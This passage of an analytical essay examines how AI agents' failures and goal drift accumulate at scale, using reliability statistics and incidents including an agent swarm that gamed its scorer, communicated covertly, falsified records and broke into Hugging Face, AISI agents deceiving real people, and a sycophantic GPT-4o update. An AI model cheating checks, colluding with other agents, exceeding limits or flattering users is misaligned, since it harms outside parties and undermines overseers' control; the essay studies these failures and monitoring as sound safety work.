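METR's data show a larger gap. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were roughly 17% to 25% as long as the 50% horizons. Ord considered the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data. The later Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to reconcile with it. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 9% as long. A constant risk would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

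One explanation is that the risk falls during a task. If the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 described a single kind of task, the average risk would be about 0.8% per minute for the first 27 minutes and 0.2% per minute from then until 4 hours 49 minutes. An agent might make its worst mistakes early, while it is still working out what the task requires.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, would also fit. For example, an agent with a half-life of 21 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the other 70% would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. Zhao proved that a curve of the type METR uses is compatible even with risks that rise during every task, if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The 9% figure is therefore evidence against one half-life for all tasks, but not against a constant risk within each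 task.

A model's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which all of a model's attempts at a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. A model can do some tasks and not others, so the task itself is a shared cause of failure.

A constant risk per step may still describe some simpler tasks well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which recorded 10,664 runs and compared nine models, reports that success declined geometrically with task length, as it would under constant risk. It concludes that success must eventually collapse on any non-trivial task, because no model's reliability per step reached 100%. As with drift, that follows only if the risk per step stays above some positive minimum and the agent can't repair its mistakes.

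None of these figures measures how long goals last. For example, a test that checked only whether GPT-5 mini's code worked could have passed the model even while it was ignoring its standing instruction. If most task failures come from a lack of skill, goals could last much longer than the half-life suggests. They could also fail sooner if an agent becomes good at its work while pursuing something else.

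### From short runs to years of operation

Short experiments are most useful for identifying mechanisms. An agent's record influences its next action, and this will matter in a system that runs for years if the system keeps reading that record. It will also matter that trained values influence what an agent does, and that an agent can learn a bad rule from a single reward. Engineers can address these mechanisms without knowing the yearly risk, for example by clearing an agent's context regularly or checking new memories before the agent uses them.

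The measured rates are much less useful for predicting behavior over long periods. The customer-service agent would have looked stable in any test that stopped at round 50. A longer test might have found other sudden failures, or might have shown the agent unlearning its mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, which by the rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of 1.25% on the risk per run. If its risk were that high, an agent doing one such job a day would have about a 1% chance of getting through a year without a wrong purchase, even if the jobs were independent and never became more difficult.

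The experiments could also overstate the danger. The researchers applied persistent pressure because they wanted to see failures, and in most runs nobody stepped in to correct the agent. Arike and colleagues doubt that real agents would face such explicit pressure or such a stark choice between two goals. They also advise against using their test to compare future models. Newer models passed the original pressure test within about a year, so a drift rate measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

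Multiplying a measured drift rate by a larger number of steps also assumes that later steps resemble the tested ones. Most of these experiments began each run with a fresh copy of the agent, so they repeatedly measured the first hundred or so steps. An agent used for years would reach its millionth step with memories, retrained weights and colleagues' notes that a fresh copy lacks. To measure the risk of drift at that step, researchers would have to let the same agent keep its history from one task to the next.

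## What live AI systems show about independence

Experiments on AI agents repeat short runs many times, and companies that use agents do much the same at a far larger scale. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. With that many agents, a risk too small for any laboratory test to detect could cause a failure nearly every month.

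### How scale multiplies steps

Take a step to be one agent-day, meaning one agent at work for one day, and suppose that the risk of defection is one in a million per step. The figure is hypothetical. If Anthropic kept 30,000 agents running for a year, the expected number of defections would be

30,000 × 365 × 10^-6 ≈ 11

Each agent would have a 99.96% chance of getting through the year without defecting. But if the agents defect independently, the chance that none of them defects is about 1 in 57,000.

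Anthropic also screened more than a billion agent decisions that August, or roughly 1,100 per agent-day. A risk of one in a million per agent-day is therefore about one in a billion per decision. Anthropic's agents make as many decisions in a month as there are self-modifications in Yudkowsky's argument, but a decision, unlike a self-modification, does not necessarily change the network that makes it.

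A shared flaw that made all 30,000 agents defect together on one day in a million would produce the same average number of defections as independent defections at that rate. But almost every year would pass with no defections, and in about one year in 2,700, all 30,000 agents would defect at once. A first year without defections would therefore be strong evidence against independent defections at this rate but almost no evidence against the shared flaw.

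Even a weak correlation greatly reduces what engineers can learn from a large number of agents. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of r, then n agents give as good an estimate of the average failure rate as

n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)

independent ones. With 30,000 agents and a correlation of 0.01, this is about 100.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for developers to predict rare failures before they release a model, using a test in which none occur. Each step is one query to a language model. The same query can produce different answers, so a model that usually refuses a dangerous request may occasionally comply. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, for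 an answer with one exact wording, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Even a refused query therefore provides information about how close the model came to complying.

Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n,

-ln p(n) ≈ C / n^k

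where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. They fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose each tenfold increase in n halves -ln p(n):

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
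|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 |

Developers who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But they could forecast that 100,000 queries would include one that gets a harmful answer about one in every seven times it is tried.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also wrote 100,000 standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In this test, forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average. The second test comes closer to measuring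 defection, although choosing an answer to a question is not the same as acting on it.

The rule of three assumes nothing about the shape of the risk, but with it, 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the risk is probably below 0.3%. Jones and colleagues' method can estimate risk beyond the tested range because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape there. They checked this assumption for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, but popular models receive billions of queries.

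The method also assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, and that the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. They calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer by multiplying together the chances that each query gets a safe answer, then subtracting the result from one. This is reasonable when a fixed model answers unrelated queries, but if an agent has a memory or reads other agents' messages, one bad answer can become input for the next. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would help with gradual changes in what users ask but could come too late for a sudden one.

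### One update, every user

Besides a network, the instances of a model in one product usually share standing instructions and the software that connects them to tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during one test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The per-step risk therefore depends on the whole system, and a careless edit to one line of shared instructions could raise it for every instance.

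Outside events can also affect every copy of a model at once. If someone publishes a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, all copies become easier to misuse on the same day. Before publication, the copies might have failed rarely and at scattered times, so a test from that period would not have shown that they could fail together.

Updates to the network itself can have the widest effect. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users excessively and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said in May that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds for good ratings went wrong in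 a similar way.

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

This case fits the definition of drift better than most laboratory results, because a learning update changed the network and the change persisted across conversations. It also shows why the choice of step matters, since the model failed once if each update is a step, but a vast number of times within a few days if each conversation is. Serving more users does not increase the number of updates, so it makes this kind of failure more harmful but not more likely.

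### The Hugging Face incident

Messages between agents can link their failures even when nobody updates the model. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Many tasks were impossible to complete by the permitted route. Some stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, found an unintended way to leave messages for one another, and began to work together. They eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

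OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 1% chance of defecting, about 12 would have joined, and almost certainly no more than 30.

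The fact that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined doesn't prove that they influenced one another. About the same number would have joined if each agent had decided separately with a 58% chance of joining. The 1,200 were the agents that had found the message board, and most of them had gone looking for a way around their task, so they weren't a random sample. The 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched.

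The timing is better evidence of a shared cause. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it on the board. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The agents' networks had not changed, but they had all received the same opportunity through the board, where they could also see that others were already using it.

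The agents also had much in common before they read the board. About 95% of them were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If they had not communicated, identical networks facing impossible tasks might still have turned to cheating in large numbers, but they could not have pooled their discoveries.

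Some agents had far more influence than others. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the newer agent. A fault in such a coordinator can spread to agents that would not have made the same mistake themselves. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent decided it should not do unauthorised harm to outside systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline.

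Independent judgment among the agents would have offered some protection. If each of the 1,200 agents had a separate 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so is about 1 in 170,000. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some of those agents thought reporting was not their task and others saw no easy way to do it, so a clear reporting channel might have helped. A few agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, so the failures were not perfectly correlated. But objections posted to other agents did not stop the attack.

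### Shared pursuit of a goal, or drift?

The agents defected, because they broke the limits OpenAI had set for their tasks. It is much less clear whether their goals drifted. Most seem to have wanted a passing score, as they had from the start. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the program that would score their work, including about 60 for whom this was the main motive. It classified only 21 as motivated by helping other agents.

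The agents' main obstacle was a false belief. They had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. This resembles Wei Dai's example of a civilisation whose AIs all accept the same bad argument, because testing whether the agents still wanted to pass would have revealed nothing unusual.

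Some of the evidence looks like a change of goal. Agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had diverged from its original task into work for the "swarm". OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident. An agent may have helped the group because it thought its own task was already lost, because it treated requests from others as instructions, or because it had come to value the group's success for its own sake. These explanations predict different behaviour once the agent leaves the board, but nobody has reported testing this.

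If there was drift, some of it may have happened earlier, during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. The agents in July could then have faithfully followed learned goals that had already drifted from the ones OpenAI intended before the first agent posted a message.

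Wijk and colleagues had only six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers warn that their AI assistants made errors and may have presented the reasoning in the transcripts too charitably, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. Their count of participants is probably more reliable than their account of motives, because judging motives requires more interpretation.

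### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

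If the 19 actions had fallen at random among the 122 runs, the expected number of runs with at least one would be

122 × (1 - (121/122)^19) ≈ 18

The actual number was ten, so the actions were clustered, partly because the models behaved differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions but accounted for only 43 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs had none.

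The difference between models doesn't explain all of the clustering. Mythos 5's 17 actions occurred in only nine of its 43 runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have occurred in about 14, and the chance of nine or fewer is about 1 in 3,000. The most likely explanation is that actions within a run often belonged to one plan. An agent that has invented an identity to win someone's trust will probably use it again, and AISI says the 19 cases were not separate incidents. Counting each action as a separate failure would therefore exaggerate how often agents decide to defect.

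Counting runs is better, but the runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This happened on the open internet, so separating the agents' own machines could not have prevented it. A number of runs also shared a cause, a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not complete the task without going beyond the intended scope. Some agents went beyond it even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts do not fully explain this behavior.

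In this case too, the agents seem to have been pursuing their assigned task. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that their actions had consequences outside the test. The incident is therefore evidence about shared causes of defection rather than about lasting changes in goals.

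### Failures that nobody counts

Researchers could estimate how often failures are shared if they had a complete list, but the public record is far from complete. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that an AI agent found in documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and two that companies disclosed anonymously. Thirteen of the 24 come from the documentation for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model may have misbehaved more than others, or Anthropic may have described its behaviour more fully. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

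Gaps in the public record probably bias it towards shared failures. An attack by 700 agents attracts investigators, while a single agent that cuts a corner may go unnoticed. Public incidents therefore show that shared failures happen, but we can't use them to estimate the beta factor, the fraction of all failures that come from a common cause.

Developers' own monitoring could provide better figures. In August 2026, Anthropic blocked more than 21,000 actions, about one in 47,000 of the decisions it screened. Not all of these would have been defections, since a monitor can also block harmless mistakes. If Anthropic published the blocks by day, task and model, researchers could test whether they were scattered or clustered. OpenAI has begun to publish regular reports of unexpected model behaviour, starting with six in September 2026.

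### How developers interrupt drift

Developers monitor their systems, restore old versions and stop runs, whereas the simple survival formula assumes that nobody intervenes. On Anthropic's main internal platform, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic designed the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a check on single actions could miss.

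The uniformity that lets one flaw affect every copy also makes repair easier. OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-4o for all users by restoring one saved version. Restoring an old version works only while that version is safe and the developers control the machines that run the new one. It also can't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, such as when agents copied some private data into a public dataset during the Hugging Face incident.

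In the repair model, the risk of permanent loss grows the longer drift goes unrepaired, and real cases varied widely in how long that took. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update after three days. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of discovering the problem, about three days after the behaviour began. At OpenAI, the first unauthorised message between agents appeared on 12 May 2026, but the alert that exposed the wider activity came almost ten weeks later, on 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand its significance.

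That outage also shows how a repair can leave the cause in place. While rebuilding the affected service in early July, OpenAI unintentionally erased the agents' first message board. It then restarted the tests, and within about a day agents had found a new way to communicate. The erased messages had spread the behaviour between agents, but new agents with the same training and similar tasks reinvented it.

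OpenAI believes that the monitor it now uses, which reads models' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitor had not been running on those tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what had happened. A monitor that reads transcripts also depends on their accuracy. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, although the falsifications they found were small trials meant to fool the test's scorer.

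After the incident OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training. It is also training new models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Every instance of those models will benefit if this works, but any gap it leaves will probably be present in every instance too.

Frequent replacement interrupts drift more thoroughly than any of these measures, because a new model starts without its predecessor's accumulated context and its developers have a chance to correct its goals before release. But each replacement could also change the goals, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general request while a human supervised. None of the measured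 work was fully autonomous. If humans do less of this work in future, a flaw in one model's goals will have more chances to affect the next model.

No deployed AI has kept a fixed set of goals long enough to test whether they would last over the long run, because developers have good reasons to retrain or retire systems well before then. Suppose 30,000 agents each ran for a year with no sign of drift, and their risks were independent. By the rule of three, an agent's risk of drift in its first year would probably be below one in 10,000. The result would give no direct information about the risk in the second year or the thousandth.
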